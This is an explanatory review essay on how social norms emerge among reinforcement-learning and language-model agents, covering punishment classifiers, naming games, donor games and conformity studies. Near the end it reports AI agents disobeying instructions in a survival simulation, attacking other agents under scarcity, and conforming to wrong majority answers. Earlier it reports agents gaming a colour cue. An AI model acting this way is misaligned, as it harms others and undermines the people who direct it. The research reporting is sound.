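Visible reputations alone do not make ordinary reinforcement learners cooperate. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that reputations could support cooperation when combined with intrinsic rewards. In the Cleanup model, the intrinsic reward was small compared with the reward from apples by the end of training. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues think the intrinsic reward mainly steered the group towards behaviour that ordinary exploration would have missed.

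The designers decided in advance that cleaning counted as contributing, so the agents did not have to work out which behaviour deserved a good reputation. If the designers had counted steps walked in a circle instead, the same formula would have rewarded agents for keeping up with one another's step counts. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that agents might instead learn what to value from what the rest of their group punishes.

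## What does a motive to punish in line with the group add?

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn what to value from the punishments around them. Each agent has a built-in motive to punish whatever the rest of the group punishes. No designer specifies which behaviour counts as contributing, so the group has to settle what to punish.

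Whenever one agent is close enough to punish another by zapping it with a beam, the whole group learns what the first agent saw and whether it fired. The agents don't need to know one another's rewards, which fairness motives require. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a shared database of drivers honking at one another, which human drivers could also add to.

Each agent uses this information in three steps:

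1. It trains a *classifier*, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability that a member of the group would zap the agent in it.
2. If it zaps someone, it receives an intrinsic reward of α when the classifier's estimate is at least 0.5, and a penalty of β when the estimate is lower. If it doesn't zap, it receives neither.
3. It learns from the sum of this intrinsic reward and the points it earns in the game. The intrinsic reward teaches it whom to zap, and the losses it suffers when others zap it teach it what to avoid.

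In the five-player game, suppose a player can pay 1 unit to fine someone 3 units, and that α is 2 and β is 4. If the classifiers predict that the group fines anyone who keeps, each of the other four players gains 1 unit overall by fining a lone free-rider. All four therefore do so, and their combined fines make free-riding unprofitable. A player who left the fining to the others would forgo that gain, so there is no second-order free-rider problem. A player who fined a contributor would lose 5 units.

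The group doesn't have to punish anyone consistently at the start. During training, the scenes that led to a zap carry the same total weight as the scenes that didn't, so the estimate can pass 0.5 for any behaviour that attracts more zaps than average. If agents firing at random happen to zap 3 per cent of the free-riders they meet and 2 per cent of the contributors, an accurate classifier would label free-riding as punishable. Agents would then start to earn the intrinsic reward for zapping free-riders, and the small difference would grow. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

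### Planting berries and cleaning rivers

They tested the agents in two games and compared them with ordinary reinforcement learners with the same beam. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, 16 agents share 384 sites that grow red, green or blue berries, and agents can replant a site in another colour. Berries grow back faster when more sites have the same colour, so a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry, the other half get 2 for a green one, and all other berries are worth 1. The agents therefore disagree about which colour to plant, and each would rather eat than plant.

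The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning the same kind.

In both games, agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned, and can turn grey after eating. Other agents can therefore see who has been working and on what. A first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second zap within 50 steps takes away 10 points and removes the agent from the game for 25 steps.

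Groups with the new motive earned more on average than ordinary learners in both games (20 runs of the planting game and 10 of the cleaning game). The most common colour took up more than half the sites on average in the planting game, and groups concentrated on one kind of pollution in the cleaning game. The earnings count the points agents lost to zaps but not the intrinsic reward, so they are a fair measure of the benefit.

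The agents did better even though the total number of zaps stayed about the same in the planting game and rose in the cleaning game. Ordinary learners also zap one another, since a frozen rival can't eat, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom the agents zapped and when.

Vinitsky and colleagues then changed parts of the design in the cleaning game, with ten runs for each change:

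- When each agent learned only from the zaps it saw itself, groups still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as with public punishments.
- When the reward and the penalty were equal, at 0.9 each, earnings fell slightly. In the main experiment, the penalty was twice the reward.
- When the classifiers went on learning throughout, earnings rose sharply at first and then fell away. In the main experiments, the designers stopped the classifiers' training after 50 or 100 million steps.

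The last result is the most worrying, because real agents would need to go on learning. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish the cause. One possibility is that once nearly everyone obeys a norm, a classifier gets few examples of violations and may stop labeling them as punishable. Galán and Izquierdo found a similar problem in Axelrod's metanorms game, where visible violations became too rare to keep agents vengeful once the norm had succeeded. Another possibility is that when most agents cooperate, most of the remaining random zaps hit cooperators, so the classifiers learn to predict punishment for cooperation.

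In some runs, the group settled on blue berries, which nobody preferred. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and zap those who plant nothing, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved. A blue field gives everyone 1 point per berry, while a red or green field gives an average of 1.5. A blue field is still better than an even mix because it produces many more berries.

These results meet two of Anagnou and Salge's tests for a norm, since behaviour within a group becomes more alike and different runs settle on different colours. The evidence that social pressure maintains the behaviour is less direct. In the planting game, agents that planted nothing or a less common colour were more likely to be targeted than those that planted the dominant one, which gave them a reason to conform. A stronger test would be to disable the beam after training and see whether the agents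 went back to planting different colours.

The designers did not choose the colour, but they helped the agents a lot. They determined which action counted as punishment, and they made agents change colour so that the classifier could judge behaviour from a single image. In an earlier version of the planting game, agents learned to exploit these colours. When nearly the whole field was one colour, there was little left to plant, and agents that had just eaten looked like free-riders even if they were not. Because agents punished others for how they looked, they learned to keep recolouring berries just to avoid looking grey. The designers had to change the rules so that agents kept their colour for longer as the field became more uniform.

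### Practice on a pointless rule

A group that has settled on a rule still has to learn to enforce it. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) studied this problem separately by choosing the rules for the agents.

Their agents live in a world with 24 types of berry, each worth 4 points. One type is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent starts getting only 1 point per berry. By then the agent may have eaten many other berries, so it can't easily work out which one caused the drop. Berries are plentiful, so this isn't a social dilemma, and a rule against the poisonous berry protects agents from their own mistakes rather than from one another.

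In some groups, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour, which the others could see but the agent itself could not. The others could then profit from zapping it:

| Agent on the receiving end | Effect on the agent that zaps | Effect on the agent it zaps | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not eaten a taboo berry | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Has eaten a taboo berry | +15 | −35 | −20 |

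The game paid this reward, in effect transferring the offender's 35 points to the punisher, who still lost 20 for using the beam. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" labeled an act unlawful and others could then take the offender's property. The equivalent in the five-player game would be an outside authority that pays a bounty for every fine on a free-rider. Enforcement is profitable from the beginning, so the experiment can't explain why anyone would enforce a rule without the bounty.

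Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations of 12 agents with one taboo and 15 with two, the second being against a harmless berry. They compared these with populations that had no taboo.

Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With a taboo, they first learned not to zap innocent agents, then to zap offenders, and finally to avoid the taboo berry. Adding a second taboo sped up this learning. Agents with two taboos broke more rules at first because there were more to break, but later they ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one taboo. They also spent less time poisoned.

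Köster and colleagues think that the pointless taboo gave agents more practice at enforcement. Chasing and zapping an offender is the same skill whichever berry the offender ate, whereas an agent has to learn separately to avoid each kind of berry. Agents learn what to avoid more easily when enforcement is swift and reliable. Differences between populations support this explanation. With one taboo, populations that punished more early in training later spent less time poisoned (correlation −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was −0.5, just short of statistical significance.

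The researchers also took agents out of the group at different stages of training and put each one in a room with only a berry or an offender. Agents from groups with both taboos were quicker to punish the offender and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. The agents had therefore learned these responses themselves and were not just reacting to other agents' behavior.

The benefit to the group as a whole was smaller. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten stages, and the second taboo significantly raised the group's total reward only in the third and fourth. It probably also helped that an agent loses very little by giving up one harmless berry out of so many. In a society with a pointless rule that required a larger sacrifice, the losses could easily outweigh the benefit of the practice.

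*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had already argued that such "silly rules" can benefit a group, for a different reason. Agents need to know whether enough others are still willing to punish, and they learn this by watching what happens when someone breaks a rule. If someone in the five-player game keeps their units only once in 100 rounds, the players rarely find out whether the others still fine free-riders. A pointless rule that someone breaks every ten rounds gives them ten times as many chances to find out. In the paper's model, groups with more silly rules do better as long as the rules themselves don't lower anyone's payoff.

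Researchers sometimes describe a norm as emerging even when they wrote it themselves. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) simulated a pandemic in which healthy agents could force infected ones into quarantine. Each agent received an intrinsic reward of 0.5 for following a norm against going out while ill and lost 0.5 for breaking it. Groups adopted the norm faster when agents could also hint at their disapproval, such as by acting coldly towards someone with symptoms. This is evidence that mild sanctions can spread a norm, but the researchers supplied both the norm and the motive to follow it.

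### Working out the norms by watching

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents have a built-in motive to enforce norms, and they comply to avoid punishment. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) roughly reversed this in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Their agents never punish anyone, but each loses reward for breaking a norm it believes the group has. The agents assume that everyone follows the same norms, and infer them from behaviour that self-interest would not explain.

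They do this with *Bayes' rule*, which specifies how much evidence should change a belief. Suppose a newcomer to the five-player game thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the group has a norm of contributing. It expects people to contribute 90 per cent of the time if the norm exists and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Each contribution it sees multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by nine. The newcomer is 45 per cent confident after two contributions and 88 per cent confident after three. If breaking the norm would lower its reward by 7, the expected loss from keeping its units is now about 6.2, which is more than the 6 it would gain. The newcomer starts to contribute, which gives the next newcomer more evidence.

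Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their agents in a world with apple trees, separate territories and a river that needed cleaning, and ran each experiment 13 times. The agents chose from a list of 68 possible norms. A newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five of the norms, such as one that required cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30 per cent dirty. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas reinforcement learners take millions of steps to learn norms from sanctions.

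The newcomer also came to believe in many norms that the others didn't have. By the end, it had learned 83 per cent of the real norms, but only 32 per cent of the norms it believed in were real. For example, the river never got very dirty because agents kept cleaning it, so newcomers sometimes concluded that it was forbidden to move around while the river was more than 55 per cent dirty. Other false norms were slight variants of real ones.

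Norms could also outlast the agents that started them. In groups of six, where a newcomer replaced each agent that died, a rule against overharvesting survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. But duties tied to particular roles often disappeared, even when agents lived for 600 steps, because newcomers had few chances to see anyone carry them out.

Three agents that started without any shared norms tried out different ones, saw what the others were trying and gradually agreed on a set. Many of these norms served no purpose. An agent that dislikes breaking norms has no reason to check whether a norm is useful, so an accidental pattern can become a rule.

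This approach is fast partly because the agents start with a list of possible norms and can predict how others would behave under each one. The larger problem is that it relies on every agent wanting to comply. Nobody would react if a selfish newcomer took as many apples as it liked, so these patterns would probably fail Anagnou and Salge's test of social maintenance. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan reply that designers can often make machines want to comply, and that sanctions matter when designers can't control the agents' motives. A company might be able to make its own agents want to comply, but it could not rely on anyone else's agents wanting to.

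### An altar and some chieftains

Many human groups have an explicit source of rules, such as the courts and guilds in Hadfield and Weingast's account of law. *Altared Environments* (Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) adds one to the berry-planting game: an "altar", a patch in the middle of the map that displays the approved colour, which was red in all the experiments. After an agent steps on the altar, it carries a record of the colour.

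They compared three versions of the game, each with 16 agents that had no social motives:

| Version | Zapping an agent that isn't red | Zapping a red agent |
|---|---|---|
| Free punishment | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden rule | +10 | −10 |
| Altar | +10 | −10 |

The numbers are what the punisher gains or loses. The agent on the receiving end always loses 10.

With free punishment, the agents never agreed on a colour. In the other two versions, more than 95 per cent of the field was red halfway through a game. Agents with the altar earned the most, not counting gains or losses from zapping others, and fewer of them were free-riding or planting other colours. They also punished violators more and more as training went on, while agents with the hidden rule largely stopped punishing anyone.

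The altar was evidently useful, but this doesn't show that the agents treated it as a source of rules. Because it always displayed red, they could have just learned to zap anyone who wasn't red. Experimenters could test this by changing the altar's colour after training and seeing whether the agents changed whom they punished. Trivedi and colleagues suggest changing the altar's content in future work.

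A group may also have several would-be authorities, and a newcomer has to work out which one the others obey. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) gave this problem to an agent run by the language model GPT-4. The agent joins a farming village called Skymeadow. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce which crop to pick, and the other villagers, who follow a fixed script, criticise anyone who picks the wrong one. The newcomer's only instruction is to be a good citizen.

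The *normative module* is an addition to the agent that uses the language model to predict whether the community, and each chieftain, would criticise a possible action. It then compares these predictions with what happens. Each chieftain has a weight, which falls when the chieftain's view predicts the villagers' reactions poorly. If each mistake halved the weight, for example, a chieftain who was wrong three times would have an eighth of the original weight.

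In one experiment, a single chieftain told everyone to pick apples, but the villagers ignored this and criticised anyone who obeyed. With five villagers, an agent with the module almost never picked apples, while an agent without it often kept doing so. With only one villager to learn from, the agent with the module often made the wrong choice. In another experiment, the villagers obeyed one of several chieftains. Agents with the module picked that chieftain's crop at least 90 per cent of the time, while agents without it often failed to settle on that crop.

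Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times and did not model the benefits of growing the same crop. The agent's motive to fit in came from its instructions. But it had learned that an announcement counts as a rule only if others act on it, a lesson missing from the altar experiment. In Hindriks and Guala's terms, the agent had to find the rule that was in equilibrium.

### Can newer models pick up an unfamiliar norm?

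More recent experiments use less familiar norms, so that a language model can't rely on what it learned from human text. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or other public place with five to nine other agents. The group follows one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as queuing in a zigzag or leaving by a particular door. When an agent breaks the norm, a red X appears over it for everyone to see.

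The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm while doing its own tasks. Li and colleagues then test it in new situations, and count a test as a success only if the newcomer completes its task without ever breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Success in a familiar place |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after being told the norm | 90.7% |
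| People, best result for each of 25 norms | 88.0% |

The models could therefore follow the norms well enough but had trouble discovering them. They learned most from breaking a norm themselves, less from seeing others break it, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. It saw other agents make 173 such moves without penalty but dropped this rule only after one of its own moves was penalized.

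*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) conjectures that newcomers will adopt a group's norms partly because they see sanctions, including those aimed at other people. If agents instead learn mainly from their own mistakes, every newcomer has to break the rules before it can learn them. Li and colleagues tried to train a small model to do better, and its success rate on unfamiliar norms rose from zero to 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

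In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found a different weakness. A newcomer joins a group of agents discussing difficult exam questions. The group refuses to share its reasoning with anyone who breaks a hidden rule of speech, such as a rule that agents must say "brimble" instead of "because". The newcomer has a selfish reason to learn the rule, since the others' reasoning helps it answer correctly.

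A record of past discussions was not enough for a newcomer to follow the group's rule, even with a strong model. Several kinds of normative module helped, but how much depended on the model and the rule. Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members odd habits that nobody enforced, such as writing in lower case. Newcomers copied these along with the real rule, and those that followed the rule best also copied the habits most. Newcomers whose modules tracked which messages had been refused copied them somewhat less.

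Newcomers kept copying even when it left less room for the rest of their answers. When they had a limit of 200 words and some members began their answers with a sonnet, most newcomers became much worse at both following the rule and answering the questions. Children also copy pointless actions, but less when it takes more effort.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that current models imitate well but can't tell which behaviour a group enforces, which may be too strong. Li and colleagues also added a habit that nobody enforced, and GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the norm. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms they tested, although it had already mastered these norms. The public red X in *NormGym* shows exactly which action was wrong, whereas a refusal to reply could be about anything in the message. Stronger models with clearer sanctions may therefore do better.

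### Punishing the reformers

A motive to punish in line with the group gives agents a reason to start enforcing a norm before it benefits anyone, and it leads them to enforce the same norm. The penalty for punishing out of line also matters. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents compete for a limited amount of reward and can report one another for breaking a norm. In the simplest version, the system removes any reported agent. An agent could therefore gain by reporting a rival that had done nothing wrong, unless false reports were penalized.

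But the motive doesn't favour good norms over bad ones. Suppose early accidents in the five-player game lead the classifiers to predict that contributors will be fined. Each player then gains 1 unit by fining a contributor, counting the intrinsic reward. A lone contributor receives 4 units from the pot and loses 12 in fines, so everyone keeps their endowment and ends with 10 units.

A player who tried to start a better norm by fining free-riders would lose 5 units for each fine. This penalty therefore protects free-riders, just as it would protect contributors under a good norm. The blue-berry groups faced a milder version of this problem, since an agent that planted red would have looked like an offender even though nobody preferred blue.

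Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or unfair norms. Köster and colleagues and Trivedi and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a useful rule for their agents. In a group without a designer, most members would have to switch at about the same time to punishing something else. That is difficult for agents that can communicate only by zapping one another, but agents that can talk could at least suggest a different colour.

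## Do norms arise among language-model agents, and from what motives?

In the simulated villages and cafés, language models joined groups that already had a norm and tried to identify it. Other researchers have put language-model agents together without a norm to see whether one develops. In the simplest of these experiments, the agents face no social dilemma and only have to agree on something, such as a name.

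### Agreeing on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play the *naming game*. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent was instructed to collect as many points as possible and had a record of its last five encounters, including its partners' choices. The prompt described a game between two players, so the agents were not told that their partner kept changing.

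The researchers tested four models from 2023 and 2024. With all four, whole groups ended up using a single letter, and the letter often differed between groups. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 nearly always repeated their first letter if it had matched (99.4 per cent of the time) and switched if it hadn't (97.3 per cent). A letter that happens to get ahead spreads, because agents using it match more often and so stay with it, while agents using the other letter keep switching to it.

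Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents seemed to have no favourite. Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance, but by their third encounter they chose it about 56 per cent of the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a *collective bias* and trace it to how agents react to their memories. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, and also failed to match both times, went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Each agent therefore had a leaning that did not show when its memory was empty.

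Once a group had agreed on a letter, the researchers also planted agents that always used the other one, to see how many it would take to convert the group. The number needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any planted agents. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

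### Did the models already know the game?

The naming game is well known in social science, so language models were probably trained on descriptions of it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models the rules and asked whether they recognised them. Most identified a coordination game and its best strategy, repeating a successful choice. Some also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the agents may therefore be reproducing published results instead of developing a convention.

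In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues asked several models how many players they thought the game had, and every answer was two. In a two-player game, it makes sense to stick to the first letter that works, but if 24 agents did that, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. The agents also gave up an established letter when enough planted agents used another, which they would not have done if they were following a script.

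The reply is convincing about which letter wins, since no textbook contains a rule that a group should prefer M to Q. It is less convincing about the rule of repeating what works and switching after a failure, because the models may well have learned that rule from human writing, and it is most of what a group needs to reach agreement.

### When large groups always agree on the same thing

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the naming game to much larger groups, using four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". Running thousands of language-model agents at once would take too much computing, so they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories. They then simulated agents that drew their words from these probabilities.

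Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents had, or create one where they had none. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". With all four models, single agents had almost no preference between "her" and "his", but groups converged on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

The larger the group, the more predictable the outcome became. These are the results for GPT-4o agents choosing between "African" and "White":

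| Agents in the group | Groups that agreed on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few lucky matches early on can put either word ahead, but in a large group the luck averages out and the agents' slight leaning determines the result. A slightly unfair coin behaves in much the same way. If it lands heads 51 per cent of the time, tails will still come out ahead in about 35 per cent of games of ten tosses, but almost never in a game of 100,000. The group size at which only one outcome remained ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

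Anagnou and Salge count the agreement in the original groups of 24 as a norm because agents that don't match lose points and different groups settle on different letters. Above Flint and colleagues' threshold, the same kind of agreement doesn't meet the requirement of multiple equilibria, because every group that reaches agreement chooses the same word. Anagnou and Salge class this case as social scaffolding, like the trading firms' race for speed. The agents still hold one another to the word, although the models' training in effect determines which word it is.

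For some pairs, a group that started with the other word would have kept it. Anagnou and Salge do not count this as a second possible outcome, because no large group reaches it from the same starting point. This standard is strict, but it separates agreements that depend on a group's history from those that depend only on the model. A designer could still start a group with the other word. A developer who tests a few dozen agents might see varied results and then find that thousands of agents all do the same thing.

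Larger groups may not always be more uniform. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how agents' opinions depended on their group's overall opinion. As groups grew from 20 agents to 500, the majority's influence stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the agents' bias towards one opinion tended to fall. A large group like this could get stuck with whichever opinion became popular first.

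### Giving to strangers

Agents gain by conforming in the naming game but by being selfish in the *donor game*. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave each of 12 agents 10 units and paired them at random for 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent could give away some of its units, and the other received twice the amount given. No two agents met again, so an agent could benefit from being generous only if this led other agents to be generous to it.

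Before donating, an agent saw what its partner had given in the previous round. It also saw what the recipient of that gift had given the round before, and so on for up to three steps. The longer record helps an agent distinguish a stingy partner from one that refused to give to a stingy agent.

Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy before the game. After the game, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran the experiment five times with each of three models. In another version, agents could give up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of their partner's.

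| Model | Cooperation over ten generations | Encounters with punishment, when allowed | Effect of allowing punishment on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose in three of five runs | 0.06% | Somewhat higher |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rose in several runs, then collapsed | 14.29% | Much lower |
| GPT-4o | Fell in all five runs | 1.65% | Little change |

Small differences in the first generation seem to have affected whether cooperation grew. In the three Claude runs where it did, first-generation agents gave away 50 to 54 per cent of their units on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Strategies also became more elaborate over the generations. One first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to start by giving 20 per cent, while one from the tenth generation planned to start with 6 per cent. For Claude, one first-generation agent planned to start with 40 per cent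 and one from the tenth generation with 62 per cent.

One explanation is that Claude agents rewarded generosity, so generous agents ended up richer and passed on their strategies. In six generations of Claude's most successful run, the survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted, compared with two generations of GPT-4o's. Cooperation grew less when agents saw only one step of their partners' history. Vallinder and Hughes note that this may be because the longer record helped agents judge the reasons for a refusal, or because it gave them more information about how generous the group was.

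But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less so. Cooperation might therefore have risen among Claude agents even if generosity had never made them wealthier. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a comparison group in which new agents rewrite old strategies but wealth doesn't determine whose strategies survive. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out the lack of such a group and includes one in its own experiment, but its agents play a different game, whose rules they don't know.

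The problem persists in newer models. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three social dilemmas. Half the prompts asked for "altruistic" strategies and half for "selfish" ones, or used similar words. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the groups earned little.

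One of their games is a public goods game that doubles contributions, like the five-player game. With 64 players instead of five, contributing 10 units leaves a player about 9.7 units worse off instead of 6, because more people share the pot. Players also saw only how many others had cooperated, not who, so unlike agents in the donor game, they could not favour partners with a good record.

### Punishing the punishers

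*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapted Axelrod's norms game for seven GPT-4 agents that could talk. Each agent could either take a test for about 50 points or cheat for about 30 more. Everyone then learned who had cheated, and the agents took turns to speak. A speaker could give up 20 points to take 90 from anyone it named. The prompt gave each agent scores out of 7 for boldness and vengefulness, the two traits in Axelrod's model, and described what they meant.

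Groups with high scores for both traits punished the most, but their behaviour varied greatly across ten runs. In one run everyone punished everyone else, and in two others nobody punished anyone. In two runs, an honest agent punished a cheat and another cheat retaliated. The agents wrote in their reasoning that they were protecting others who used the same strategy.

In two runs almost everyone cheated, and other agents punished those that punished cheating, because they judged it disruptive to punish someone for what nearly everyone did. Horiguchi and colleagues call this a kind of metanorm, a rule about enforcement. Axelrod's metanorm had the opposite effect, since it made agents punish those who let cheats off. The behavior in these two runs more closely resembles the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found in some cities.

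Two runs are too few to establish that the agents had such a norm. The agents' reasoning is also weak evidence of their motives, since a model can write a plausible justification for an action that has some other cause.

The researchers then let success determine which agents reproduced. In one version, a language model wrote a short personality description for each agent instead of giving it scores, and reworded the descriptions each generation. The five trials had quite different results after 40 generations. Cheating remained common in one, while cheats soon disappeared from two others. The trials started with different personalities, which may explain the different results more than anything the agents worked out together.

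### Who supplied the motive?

Anagnou and Salge mainly object that the experimenters in these studies supplied the incentives. They instructed agents in the naming game and the donor game to collect as many points or units as they could, and in the donor game the richest agents also survived. Horiguchi and colleagues went further and wrote vengefulness into the prompt. Older mathematical models already predict that conventions and punishment can develop under such incentives. The experiments show that language models can sustain norms when they have something to gain or lose, but not what the models would value without being told.

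Many experiments with people also specify payoffs, but researchers already know a lot about what people care about outside the laboratory. In ordinary use, a language model seldom has a score to maximise. A company might tell an agent to "get a good deal" from a supplier's agent, but the model has also learned to be helpful to those it deals with. If many such agents deal with one another, the norms they develop will depend on which of these aims affects their behaviour more.

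Despite this objection, the experiments provide some evidence about motives. Claude and GPT-4o agents had the same instructions and payoffs in the donor game, but their behavior moved in opposite directions. Something besides the prompt must have affected them, though the experiments can't identify what it was.

Anagnou and Salge distinguish stakes by where they come from. A *context-level stake* exists only while the prompt contains it, like the points in the naming game. An *emulated stake* comes from training and persists across prompts. A model first learns to predict a vast amount of text, most of it written by people who care what others think, and may come to act as though it cared too. Developers then fine-tune it, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer, which can make it tend to please people. Anagnou and Salge call these stakes "emulated" to avoid claiming that anything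 really matters to the model.

Comparing prompts can help separate stakes set by the prompt from those learned in training. In the five-player game, a prompt that tells an agent to maximise its units gives it a stake. A prompt that says only that five colleagues are sharing a pot leaves the model to act as though units, fairness or the colleagues' good opinion mattered. If agents behave differently under the second prompt, the difference suggests what they brought from training. Researchers can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning to see at which stage of training a stake arose.

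### What models may bring from training

The best evidence for emulated stakes that Anagnou and Salge review concerns conformity. Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked models questions that the models could answer correctly on their own, but showed them the same wrong answer from every other supposed participant. Although the prompt didn't ask them to agree, the models often switched to the wrong answer, especially when the majority was large or they were less certain. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions reduced this conformity, sometimes sharply, which suggests that the tendency to conform came from the earlier stage of training.

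A model might copy others because they could be right, a motive that no one can reward or punish. To exclude this motive, Bito and colleagues (2026) had models vote in simulated meetings on questions with no correct answer. Five of the six models conformed more when the vote was public, when it would count in a performance review, or when they would go on working with the same colleagues. This looks like a concern for approval, which could support a norm.

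But neither experiment produced a norm. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the other participants were lines of text that could not react to anything the model did. Anagnou and Salge call the result an *emulated regularity*, because people once maintained it by reacting to one another, but the models never have. Unlike a pedestrian who waits at an empty crossing, the models don't belong to a community that enforced the rule and could do so again. To find out whether their conformity could support a norm, researchers would have to put several models together and let them reward or punish disagreement.

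Laurito and colleagues (2025) found that language models also prefer text written by language models. The models chose between human-written and machine-written product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries, and picked the machine-written version more often than human judges did. This preference could lead businesses and researchers to use language models for their writing, because other language models will be reading it. But this is weaker evidence than the work on conformity that models have a stake in what others do. The models may just favour a familiar style, and nothing that others did could make them better or worse off.

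Evidence of a wish to survive is weaker still. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents in a simulated world where they died if they ran out of energy. When a task required crossing a lethal area, only 33 per cent of GPT-4o agents did as instructed, and several other models did no better. Under extreme scarcity, agents running on the strongest models attacked others, in some cases more than 80 per cent of the time. The prompt did not tell the agents to stay alive, but it did say they could die. Death is nearly always bad in human writing, so a model that continues the story in a likely way will make its character avoid dying.

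Models can also recognise a situation from their training, as Barrie and Törnberg argued about the naming game. Takata and colleagues (2025) simulated the El Farol Bar problem, a well-known puzzle about a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't too crowded. Their GPT-4o agents had no payoffs. The agents began using shared hashtags, and some left the bar "for the collective good". The researchers took this as a sign of social motives. However, the prompt named the El Farol Bar, so the model may have known how people are supposed to behave in the puzzle. Changing the name to "Bar" made no difference, but the model could still have recognised the puzzle from its structure.

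### Warnings on Moltbook

Agents also interact with one another outside the laboratory, where nobody designs the payoffs. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, many of which run on software called OpenClaw. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments to see how agents react when others post instructions that might be risky to follow.

A post counted as an instruction if it contained a term from a word list, such as "run", "must" or "how to", and 18.4 per cent of posts did. A comment counted as enforcing a norm if it contained a listed warning, such as "unsafe" or "against rules". Most comments were neutral, but warnings made up a larger share of the replies to instructions than of the replies to other posts. Insults were rare in both cases.

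Manik and Wang describe this as an early form of social regulation. The word lists make it hard to tell whether they are right, since "you must read this poem" would count as an instruction, and a comment that admiringly calls an idea "risky" would count as a warning. Even if the agents did warn one another about real dangers, they may have been doing on Moltbook what they would do in a conversation with a single user, because developers train language models to add warnings to risky advice.

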